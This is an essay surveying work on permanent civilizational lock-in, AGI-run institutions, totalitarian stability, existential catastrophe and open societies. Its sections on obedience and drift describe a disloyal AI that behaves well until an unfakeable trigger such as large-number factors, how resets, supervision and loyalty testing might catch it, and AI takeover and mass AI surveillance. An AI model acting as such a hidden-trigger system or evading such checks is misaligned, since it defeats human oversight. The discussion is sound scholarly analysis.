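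A single copy of a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three copies, an error gets through only if two of them flip on the same day. That is very rare, but a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would still contain about two million errors after a billion years. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without error.

An earthquake could destroy all five copies if they were in one building. So Finnveden considers keeping five copies at each of five sites, and assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and that somebody replaces a lost site within a day. The chance that at least one site is always working for a billion years is 99.96%. This requires 25 times the original storage.

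Protecting the data for much longer would not take much more storage. By the same method, seven copies of each bit at six sites, or 42 times the original storage, would protect the data about as well for a trillion years. This fits Sandberg and Armstrong's finding that the number of backups needs to grow only with the logarithm of time.

These figures assume that the sites fail independently. If there were even a one in 100 million chance each year of losing all the sites at once, the data would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. The scheme also needs a working civilization to supply electricity and replace old hardware. Finnveden and colleagues therefore conclude only that nothing short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy a well-protected institution.

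### Building systems that obey

A permanent institution must preserve its constitution and also ensure that it is obeyed. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. But they suspected that people could solve it with enough time and effort, and that AGI could then serve an institution more faithfully than people do. Most people also care about things like survival, status and sex, whereas designers might build an AGI to pursue only one goal. They could also test it in many simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts directly.

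A permanent institution would need only a fairly easy version of alignment. Its AI systems would not have to be superhuman or share their founders' values exactly. Founders might well prefer a slightly imperfect copy of their values to many human generations that each changed those values a little. The systems also would not have to compete with unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could ban those and take as long as it needed to study its own.

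Only an institution that is already dominant can have this last advantage. Before it becomes dominant, founders who use slow and careful methods might lose to rivals who don't.

If alignment fails, ordinary human politics probably won't continue either. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world if people kept building more capable systems without solving alignment, though people could still agree not to build such systems.

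### Preventing drift

Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still learn something that changes its values. This would be easy to prevent if an AGI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never touched, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI is similar, nobody could be sure that new experiences would never shift its goals. The concepts in a goal might also change meaning. For example, a system meant to preserve democracy has to decide what counts as democracy in a society its founders never imagined.

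Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe how an institution could stay the same even if its individual systems sometimes drifted. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also brief several copies differently and have them debate the decision, so that the answer didn't depend on how it presented the facts.

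Resetting every system constantly would make the institution incompetent, because some jobs take years of experience. A research engineer might have to think about one problem for a long time. Copies of the engineer that had spent much less time on the problem could check each of its designs, and other systems could keep testing its loyalty.

Testing could miss a disloyal system, which might behave well until it received a signal that no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for the testers to factor. The system could easily check that the factors were correct. The institution could respond by closely supervising any system that received such an unprecedented input, or by examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

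A majority vote is very effective against random drift. Suppose nine systems judge a case, and each has an independent 5% chance of having drifted. The chance that most have drifted is about one in 30,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the same argument misleads all nine, the vote does not reduce that chance.

In the online discussion of the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, one reader imagined a civilization permanently committed to maximizing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's systems share, so they all accept it and start producing something other than pleasure. The reader doubted that anyone could design a filter to block every argument of this kind.

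The response in the discussion was that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative". It could give most systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and forbid all of them from doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The paper describes the even more extreme option of also halting technological progress, so that the institution never faces a dilemma it hasn't already considered.

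The reader objected that knowing values could be made permanent means little without knowing what would be lost. If the only way to do it sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value, that would be more important to know than that it was possible. This seems right, especially since Bostrom classifies permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that institutions that keep reflecting might all converge on similar behaviour. If so, only institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy could preserve a wide range of values.

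### Suppressing rivals

Suppose an institution has solved these problems and has no military or economic equal. Its machines could produce its energy, run its factories and command its army, so people couldn't bring it down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for that.

At the extreme, Finnveden and colleagues imagine a separate loyal AGI system watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that could probably match the computing power of a human brain. Watching eight billion people at that price would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would be under $20 trillion a year after 20 years, and AGI might make the world much richer by then.

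They doubt that an institution would need to go this far. It might only have to prevent people from acquiring enormously destructive weapons, building a military force to match its own, or settling parts of space beyond its control. In principle it could let people say what they liked and even vote to change its policies, but it might have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its own systems. It might also have to ban more advanced AI, because its systems could not reliably supervise machines much more capable than themselves.

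Finnveden and colleagues are least sure here about computer security. An attack that a decentralized world could survive might be disastrous for a world run by one institution.

Even a perfectly secure institution would protect people only if its goal required it to. The paper notes that an institution whose goal did not depend on humans could in principle replace the entire population with loyal machines.

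### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing values and suppressing rivals are solid, but they are less certain that AGI systems would keep pursuing the intended values. They know of no specific, credible objection to complete stability but can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

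They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long without economic growth or technological progress. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and might bring encounters with aliens or unforeseen physical events. They think aliens are the most likely of these to end an otherwise permanent order. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

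These probabilities are about whether such a society is possible, not whether a particular one would survive. The paper defines a stable institution as one that an extremely well-informed observer would think very likely to last. This observer has watched millions of similar civilizations but still can't predict things like the weather. Someone could think there is a 20% chance that stable institutions are possible, and that if they are, a well-built one would almost certainly last.

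### What counts as lock-in

People often call a permanent arrangement "locked in". Finnveden and colleagues say that an important feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is so many independent groups setting off into space that nobody can ever coordinate them again.

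Global value lock-in is a special case. Before it happens, powerful people or machines might come to adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilization ends, but the paper also counts shorter cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect the value of the future.

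Ord defined lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on who is able to make the change. For example, machines might enforce a law that they have the power to repeal but were designed to want to keep forever. It is hard to say whether changing that law is impossible. But under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the law is locked in if we can confidently predict that the machines will never repeal it.

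They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a dictator who permanently imposes his first idea of a good society from a society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows. But he finds the term awkward, because it suggests a state that nobody could escape and because there is no sharp line between notable and minor uncertainty. He prefers to ask whether an event has effects that could easily have been otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. For example, if either the United States or China became the dominant world power after superintelligence arrived, its form of government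 might later change completely, but which country had won could still affect how good the far future was.

### How temporary power could become permanent

The founders of a permanent institution wouldn't need to make it permanent at once. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the founders could first make it stable for a few decades, then use that time to improve the technology or decide what values to preserve. They might have selfish reasons to do so, because AGI could speed up social and technological change so much that human leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power, or even alive, for the rest of their natural lives.

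A world government might entrench itself for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". The arithmetic is the same as in Ord's risk budget, except that the risk here is that the regime ends.

In MacAskill's example, if the government has a 90% chance of getting through each stage, it has a 17% chance of surviving the first 17 stages, which together last 1.3 million years. But it is certain to fall eventually, because the risk per stage never shrinks. If its chance of falling halved with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

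MacAskill also thinks the future could become fixed without a world government. Countries could sign treaties and have AGI systems enforce them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could ever conquer another. He thinks this is more likely than not for star systems, since defenders could see an invasion coming years ahead and surround themselves with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships. The groups that first settled the stars might then keep them indefinitely. He adds that ideas could still spread between these groups, so their values could change even if borders stayed fixed.

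He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover.

### Objections to permanent values

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes a similar argument, comparing the present to molten glass that people can still shape before it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that early flexibility gives way to later rigidity, that society is now relatively flexible, and that people can shape its future values.

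Robin Hanson makes more specific objections in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that MacAskill's book confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. One immortal power with stable values might take over the world and impose them. Or many competitors might keep evolving in a stable universe until the values that spread best became the most common, without anyone having chosen them.

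Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values or a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". And one can easily imagine immortals who go on competing with one another.

These are good objections to any argument that relies on immortality alone. The mechanism that Finnveden and colleagues describe adds resets, supervision and testing, which cities and firms can't apply to their members' minds. But the comparison with software still raises a problem, because old programs often stop working when everything around them has changed, even if every bit is intact. A stored mind woken after a million years might be just as out of date. The institution would then have to either teach it a great deal, which could change its values, or keep the world simple enough for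 it to understand.

Hanson is sceptical that a single AI system will suddenly become far more powerful than everyone else, which he says is the only scenario MacAskill mentions that seems remotely capable of producing a takeover. Finnveden and colleagues' scenario doesn't require such a leap, because the great powers could found the institution by agreement. However, Finnveden and colleagues consider reaching that agreement a much larger obstacle than the economic cost.

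MacAskill's book recommends limits on competition between countries, so that no set of values wins before people have had time to reflect. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to enforce such limits might make its own values permanent. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition alone.

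## A permanent dictatorship and other stable but flawed civilizations

An institution that could preserve any values for millions of years could preserve terrible ones. Whether a civilization under it would be secure depends on what security is meant to protect. People disagree about whether three imaginary civilizations would count as secure: a totalitarian world state, a rich economy of machines that feel nothing, and a comfortable society that stays on Earth and blocks all further technology.

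### Caplan's totalitarian world state

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan considers whether a regime like Stalin's could last. By "totalitarian" he means a government that tries to remake human nature, and so has to terrorize people on an enormous scale. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China together killed about 110 million civilians. None stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or an accident.

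Caplan mostly thinks it was an accident that past totalitarian regimes didn't last. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only to foreign armies, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan rejects the idea that poor performance brought down the communist regimes, because they were most secure when they were starving millions of people and began to reform when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks new leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He admits that the evidence is thin, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc amounts to about one observation.

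Comparisons with freer countries sapped the Soviet Party's faith. A regime can shut out such comparisons, as North Korea does, but it then also shuts out foreign ideas, falls behind, and may become so weak that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A world state would escape this dilemma because it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, because officials can apply the rule "Avoid all change" more reliably than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

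Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states, like the three that divide the world in George Orwell's *1984*, could be nearly as stable. Their leaders would have no happier country to compare with their own, and each state would only have to keep up with other stagnant ones. The main danger would be secession, because any new country might liberalize and make the others look bad.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease in that time, and rises to 25% if that number drops to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3% if parents are free to use it as they like and 10% if governments regulate it extensively, because a government could use the screening to breed out dissent.

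These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where Caplan writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means a better than even chance, his 25% figure implies an overall probability above 12.5%, more than twice his estimate of 5%. That estimate implies that the chance of the world becoming a single country is below 20%. Perhaps he expects a world government so loose that its members would still count as independent countries.

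A regime can also last 1,000 years without being permanent. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each century, it has a 35% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Caplan's 5% is therefore an upper limit on his probability that a permanent regime will emerge in the next 1,000 years, which could be far lower. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview of the subject, likewise considers such a regime not particularly likely but impossible to dismiss.

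Both works raise Bostrom's concern that totalitarians could capture a body set up to prevent other global catastrophes. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thinks people often overestimate the need for drastic measures, and he fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could be used to justify a world government.

### Flawed realization and permanent stagnation

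In Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes, a permanent totalitarian state could fall into one of two classes, depending on its technology. If it had reached technological maturity, it would be a *flawed realization*, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". If it had stagnated first, as Caplan expects, it would count as permanent stagnation.

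Bostrom calls a civilization *dismally* flawed if it allows people to realize only a small part of the value they could otherwise have realized, so one that permanently lost a tenth of its potential value would not qualify. He calls a civilization *irremediably* flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right later, which rules out one that lost nearly all of its potential value for ten thousand years and then reformed.

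Flawed realization has two versions. In an *unconsummated* realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is again a wealthy society with nobody conscious to enjoy it, this time because unconscious machines have replaced biological minds. This could happen if computers cannot be conscious, or if competition favours minds without feelings because they run more efficiently. The machines might sincerely report that they were conscious, so an outside observer could easily mistake their world for a success.

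Milder cases also qualify. There might be conscious beings but far fewer than the resources could support, or vast numbers of them living much less happily than they could have. Or they might be very happy but lack some other crucial ingredient of a good life. Bostrom adds that if helping wild animals matters a great deal, a mature civilization that never helped them could count as a flawed realization.

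In an *ephemeral* realization, humanity at first uses its mature technology well, but the way it reached maturity ensures that this good state will later degenerate. The irreversible splintering into factions that Bostrom fears would be one cause. Such a civilization would not be secure even if its early centuries had happy people, excellent technology and almost no immediate danger of extinction, because security depends on risk over its whole future.

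Permanent stagnation can be a collapse from which people never recover, or a *plateau*, where progress levels off somewhere above the present level but far below the maximum. The comfortable society that blocks further technology would be on a plateau. Even if its people were healthy, free and at peace, and banned only new inventions, Bostrom would still class their society as an existential catastrophe if the ban were permanent, because his criteria for stagnation depend on a civilization's technology and not on how good its members' lives are.

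Bostrom concedes that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition. He objects to stagnation because mature technology could support many good lives, so someone who sees no value in creating extra people could agree that the comfortable society had stagnated and not mind much.

### Protecting potential or merely lasting

If existential security protects humanity's potential, as Ord holds, the first two of these civilizations don't qualify because they have already suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether the third has too depends on how much potential a society loses by giving up new technology.

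However, on a careless reading of "low and stays low", a hopeless tyranny or even a dead planet would count as secure. A civilization that has permanently lost nearly all its potential has almost nothing left to lose, so its risk of a further existential catastrophe is close to zero in every later century. Ord's definition works only if we measure risk from a point before the loss, or add that no existential catastrophe has happened yet.

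Someone who cares only whether civilization lasts would judge the same three cases differently. A totalitarian world state might pass if it could also protect itself from physical dangers. Caplan's evidence on this is mixed. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. These mistakes happened partly because one man's quirks could decide the fate of millions, and partly because subordinates were afraid to report bad news, which came close to dissent. But Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably quickly once he made them the overriding priority. A totalitarian world state might therefore deal well with an asteroid that its leader took seriously, but badly with an accident that officials were hiding from him.

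The machine economy could pass the test of persistence more easily. Bostrom counts any intelligent life from Earth as humanity, and he takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Machines without consciousness could do all of that, so humanity in this sense would not have gone extinct. But anyone who takes survival to mean the survival of conscious beings would say that everyone had died. So even this test requires deciding what has to persist, which is hard to do without asking what is valuable.

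The comfortable society fails even this test. Unless its members already have the technology to leave the Earth, they will still be there when the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable, however peaceful and careful they are. They could lift the ban in time, but only if they had kept enough scientific skill to start inventing again after hundreds of millions of years. They could also exempt space travel from the ban, but settlers beyond the authorities' reach might not obey the rest of it. Caplan's world state would face the same problem if it stayed stable by stagnating, because a tyranny can outlast life on Earth only if it has, or allows, the technology to leave.

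Making a bad civilization last longer may also do harm. Caplan notes that totalitarianism would probably not cause extinction, since three-quarters of Cambodians survived more than three years under the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime per head. But he adds that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". If so, asteroid defences built by such a regime would make the future worse.

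A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 online summary of an argument against focusing only on existential risk, doubts that the far future will contain vast numbers of people whose lives are worse than death, because they could end their lives. This seems too optimistic, since a totalitarian regime that could watch everyone might well prevent suicide, particularly if it needed workers.

A third standard comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes. Adams bases this part of ethics on a shared commitment to the human future as a vast project, which includes a more just society, the pursuit of knowledge, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and the lives of our children and grandchildren. He values continuity with the past as well as the total amount of happiness. A totalitarian state that stamped out art and science would abandon nearly the whole project, and machines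 with no inner life perhaps would too. The comfortable society would continue much of it but cut short the pursuit of knowledge, and the whole project would end with the Earth.

### A decent future worth a tenth of the best

The hardest case, which the three examples leave out, is a stable civilization that almost everyone alive today would be delighted to join but that falls far short of what was possible. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine such a civilization, a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, animals suffer very little, and science continues to advance safely.

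They compare this with a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. They call a future worth at least half as much "mostly great", and one worth at least 90% as much a "eutopia". They conclude that common-sense utopia could easily fail to be even mostly great.

One reason is scale, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a civilization that never left the solar system, even if its people were no happier. Another is the treatment of digital minds, which might greatly outnumber humans. If people own these minds as software, the minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If they receive full voting rights, they might soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter most. Moral theories also disagree about what makes a life go well. If only conscious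 experience matters, the best use of resources might be to create beings in permanent bliss. But if autonomy, friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a universe full of such beings might be almost worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which of these views is right. They argue that a civilization could make one such mistake without noticing, since everybody alive might approve, and that no choice is safe on every reasonable view. They point out that severe moral errors have been normal. For most of the time since farming began, societies accepted practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

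They illustrate how one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future by treating its value as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a civilization that scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 10% of the maximum, as is one that scores about 0.63 on all five. If the scores are independent and every value is equally likely, the average score is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 3% of the maximum. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 3.4%.

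These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. They may not be, because a wise civilization might get most of them right and a foolish one most of them wrong. If they are independent, fewer than one future in a thousand is worth at least half of the maximum. If the five scores always rose and fell together, 13% of futures would be. The model shows how very good futures could be rare, but nobody knows how many factors there are or how closely they are related.

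### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill compares such shortfalls with the danger of catastrophe by calculating the expected value of the future. This is the probability that humanity survives this century (Surviving) multiplied by the average value of the future if it does (Flourishing). In his illustration, which is close to his own view, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best feasible futures, so the expected value is 8% of that value.

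Removing every threat to survival would raise this from 8% to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best possible surviving futures | Second gain divided by first |
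|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

These figures measure the potential gain, not how easy it is to achieve. MacAskill thinks work on Flourishing is probably less tractable than work on survival, so he claims only that the two have roughly the same priority.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* explains that a civilization fails to "survive", in the sense used here, if anything locks it into a future of almost no value, even if nobody dies. The totalitarian world state and the machine economy would therefore mostly count as failures to survive. The low figure for Flourishing describes civilizations that have escaped such outcomes.

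It is unclear whether a civilization that settled permanently at 10% would be secure, because it would be exactly at Greaves's suggested threshold for an existential catastrophe, a loss of 90% of expected value. A slightly worse civilization would count as a catastrophe and a slightly better one would not, although people might live in much the same way in both.

An average of 10% can also describe two different situations. One civilization might be certain to end up with 10% of the best feasible value. Another might have a one in ten chance of achieving the best feasible future and otherwise achieve almost nothing. Both have the same expected value, so they score the same in MacAskill's calculation. But neither seems secure in Ord's sense, because the first has already permanently lost most of its prospects and the second has a 90% chance of losing nearly all of them.

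Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity, lowering the value of all future civilization by 5%. Without the world government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it would be if there were no danger, compared with 95% if the government is formed. A rule to minimize existential risk would favour the world government, the worse option, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

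The example assumes that the danger lasts only one century. If terrorists instead posed a 1% risk in every century, civilization could expect to last only about 10,000 years without the government. Giving up 5% of a much longer future would then be well worth it. A civilization may have to accept some permanent flaws to be secure, so a definition of security that allowed none would probably be useless.

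### Whether anyone can measure such a loss

The claim that a wonderful future might be worth only a tenth of the best one depends on how we measure value. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. If common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best feasible future, then a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction is as good as common-sense utopia for certain, and an 11% chance of the best future would be better.

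Most people would probably refuse that gamble, and many would refuse one with even odds. By this definition, refusing even odds means that common-sense utopia is worth more than half as much as the best future. One way to justify this judgement is to say that value has an upper limit, so that each further galaxy of happy people adds less than the one before. A modest civilization might then already be close to the limit. If common-sense utopia is worth 90% of the best future and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to reach it, certain survival would add 18 percentage points of value and perfecting the future only 8, which is the reverse of MacAskill's result.

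Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and that some reasonable moral views allow no such numerical comparisons. But they argue that it is surprisingly hard to construct a plausible theory on which near-best futures are easy to reach. *Against Maxipok* points out that even if value has an upper limit, badness probably has no corresponding lower limit. A theory with only an upper limit could imply that the worst futures outweigh the best ones, so that preventing extinction might make things worse on the whole.

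One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks there may be almost no intermediate cases, because most things a civilization could lock in would leave it less than 10% as good as it might have been, and so would be existential catastrophes. The commenter accepts some exceptions, such as a civilization that uses its half of the universe well while another wastes the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a different reason to expect intermediate cases. The value of a society under an immortal dictator would depend on what the dictator wanted, which could be anything from the worst possible world to the best. The dictator might even choose to give up power.

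### Whether a flaw is permanent

All these verdicts also assume that the civilization will never recover, which an observer could rarely know. Bostrom points out that a plateau is less likely to hold over longer periods. Suppose the comfortable society has a 0.1% chance each century of abandoning its ban on new technology. The ban will last about 100,000 years on average, far longer than recorded history, but it will almost certainly end long before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. If the society then developed safely to maturity, the ban would have been a long delay, not an existential catastrophe.

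Change is possible even under machines with fixed goals. The concepts in those goals could shift. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, which could eventually let a civilization escape by accident. An institution might prevent some of these changes with the resets and supervision described earlier, but it would be hard to prove that it had prevented them all.

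The age of a regime is also weak evidence that it is permanent. Suppose an observer thinks a regime is equally likely to be permanent or to have a one in 10,000 chance of falling each century. If it is still in power after 10,000 years, she should raise her estimate that it is permanent only from 50% to about 50.2%. Yet a regime with that chance of falling would last a million years on average, a thousandth of a billion-year future.

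Such regimes would be dangerous despite this uncertainty, because people would have to decide whether to risk creating one without knowing how long it would last. A regime with a 10% chance of being permanent would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from the moment it took power, and it might be replaced by something worse. Some flawed civilizations would also be more likely to recover than others. People suffering under a totalitarian state would have reason to want change, whereas in an economy of machines without consciousness, nobody would suffer and the machines might have no reason to bring conscious beings back.

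## The open-ended society that survives by correcting its errors

A civilization is stuck with a terrible flaw only if nobody can correct it. Some philosophers conclude that a civilization that wants to last should protect its ability to find and correct mistakes rather than aim for any fixed condition. Such a civilization would never be out of danger, but it would survive by solving the new problems it met in every century.

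### Rulers whom voters can dismiss

The political version of this idea comes from Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper thought political philosophers since Plato had asked the wrong question, which was who should rule. Plato answered that the best people should, and in Popper's reading he also wanted them to stop change because he thought it led to decay. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) restated his replacement question, which was how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

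He thought the best answer so far is a constitution that lets a majority vote dismiss the government. He didn't claim that majorities are usually right. The Athenians knew that a popular vote could give a leader the powers of a tyrant, and they sometimes banished a man purely as a precaution. But elections limit how long a mistake lasts, whereas a bad dictator may stay for life. Suppose voters choose so badly that every election has an even chance of producing a bad government, regardless of earlier results. With elections every five years, the chance that the next fifty years bring nothing but bad government is only one in 1,024.

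Popper cared about the details of voting for the same reason. Under proportional representation, a governing party that has lost its majority can often stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party. He preferred two large parties, because a defeated one has to look hard for new ideas. This argument is more doubtful than his main one, since voters have removed many governments under proportional representation, and two large parties can share the same mistake.

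Popper's approach is almost the opposite of relying on a wise singleton. *Who Should Decide?* (2010) summarizes his reasoning that we can rarely rely on a government to be good and wise, so we should design institutions that limit the damage a bad one can do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted the people and institutions of an open society to have the critical spirit of natural science. But elections alone protect people mainly from their rulers, and an asteroid or a new plague could still destroy a society that changes its government regularly.

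### Static and dynamic societies

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, applies the idea to every kind of danger in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He divides societies into static and dynamic. The summary *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* (2021) explains that people in a static society suppress creativity, so change takes generations and individuals hardly notice it. In a dynamic society, change is fast enough for people to see in their lifetimes.

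Deutsch explains static societies by the kind of ideas that survive in them. Some ideas spread because people examine them and find them useful, while others, which he calls anti-rational memes, spread by disabling people's ability to criticize them. A taboo, for example, can last for centuries if parents teach their children that even questioning it is wicked. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026), a sympathetic article, counts feudal Europe as static and says that static societies dominate human history. Deutsch regards Athens as an early dynamic society and Sparta as a static one. He thinks the West has been moving from static to dynamic since the Enlightenment.

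David Deutsch proposes two maxims, that problems are inevitable and that problems are soluble. The first holds because nobody can foresee what people will discover or where those discoveries will lead. By the second he means that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, though he doesn't promise that they will find it in time.

Deutsch's main example of a static society that failed is Easter Island, whose people put up hundreds of huge stone statues and lost their forests. According to *The Beginning of Infinity*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, he contrasts his view with that of the broadcaster David Attenborough, who saw a magnificent civilization that failed because it destroyed its environment. Deutsch is more struck by how alike the statues are. To him they suggest a people who did the same thing for generations and had no tradition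 of inventing anything else when the trees ran out. He argues that every society makes mistakes, so we need to explain why the islanders failed to correct theirs.

Some archaeologists doubt that Easter Island's population collapsed before Europeans arrived in 1722, and blame later slave raids and imported diseases for most of the damage. Deutsch concedes that the islanders may not have mismanaged their forest. But if they adapted to losing it, the island is a poor example of a society that could not solve new problems.

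Athens is also an awkward case, because Sparta defeated it and ended its golden age. Deutsch knows that earlier dynamic societies were short-lived, and regards each loss as a tragedy. But the historical record contains many static societies that lasted for centuries and only one dynamic society that has lasted about as long. Three centuries of survival are also weak evidence about the next thousand, because even a civilization with a 10% risk of destruction per century would have a 73% chance of lasting three.

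### The argument in steps

Deutsch's case against static societies doesn't depend on Easter Island. We can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Every society keeps meeting problems that nobody foresaw.
2. Some of these problems will destroy a society that doesn't solve them.
3. Solving an unforeseen problem takes new knowledge.
4. A static society creates almost no new knowledge.
5. So a problem that it can't solve will eventually destroy every static society.

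Suppose a society has a 10% chance each century of meeting a new problem that would be fatal if unsolved. A static society that solves none of these problems would more likely than not perish within seven centuries, while a dynamic society that solves 99 out of 100 would last 100,000 years on average.

Humanity has nonetheless survived for about 200,000 years, mostly in static societies, because there were many of them and when one died out, others remained. A static society that covered the whole world would have no others to replace it. Deutsch's argument is therefore strongest against a permanent worldwide ban on new technology, or against the stagnant world state that Caplan imagines.

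The argument doesn't show that dynamic societies are secure. Even a society that solves 99 out of 100 fatal problems will eventually perish unless its failure rate keeps falling. Its inventions also create new dangers. If fatal problems became twice as common each century while the society halved the share it failed to solve, its risk would stay the same. Deutsch gives some reason for hope, because a good explanation often solves problems that its discoverer never thought about. The germ theory of disease, for example, helped doctors deal with infections that nobody had yet identified. But this doesn't show that solutions will multiply faster than dangers, as Ord's falling risk would require.

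A society might also get around the fourth premise by being static in some ways and inventive in others. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that lets some of its machines do engineering but forbids them to do philosophy. Deutsch's account suggests that this would be hard, since people who learn to criticize one thing may go on to criticize others. Soviet history supports both sides. The Soviet Union suppressed political dissent and still built a hydrogen bomb. But it also banned modern genetics for years because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had Stalin's support, and Soviet biology suffered badly.

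The first premise would be false in a civilization that had nothing left to discover. If it already knew how to deal with every danger, it could survive by applying what it knew, and freedom to experiment might only add risk. Deutsch denies that this could happen, because he thinks knowledge can grow without limit. Bostrom assumes that at least the important capabilities have a limit.

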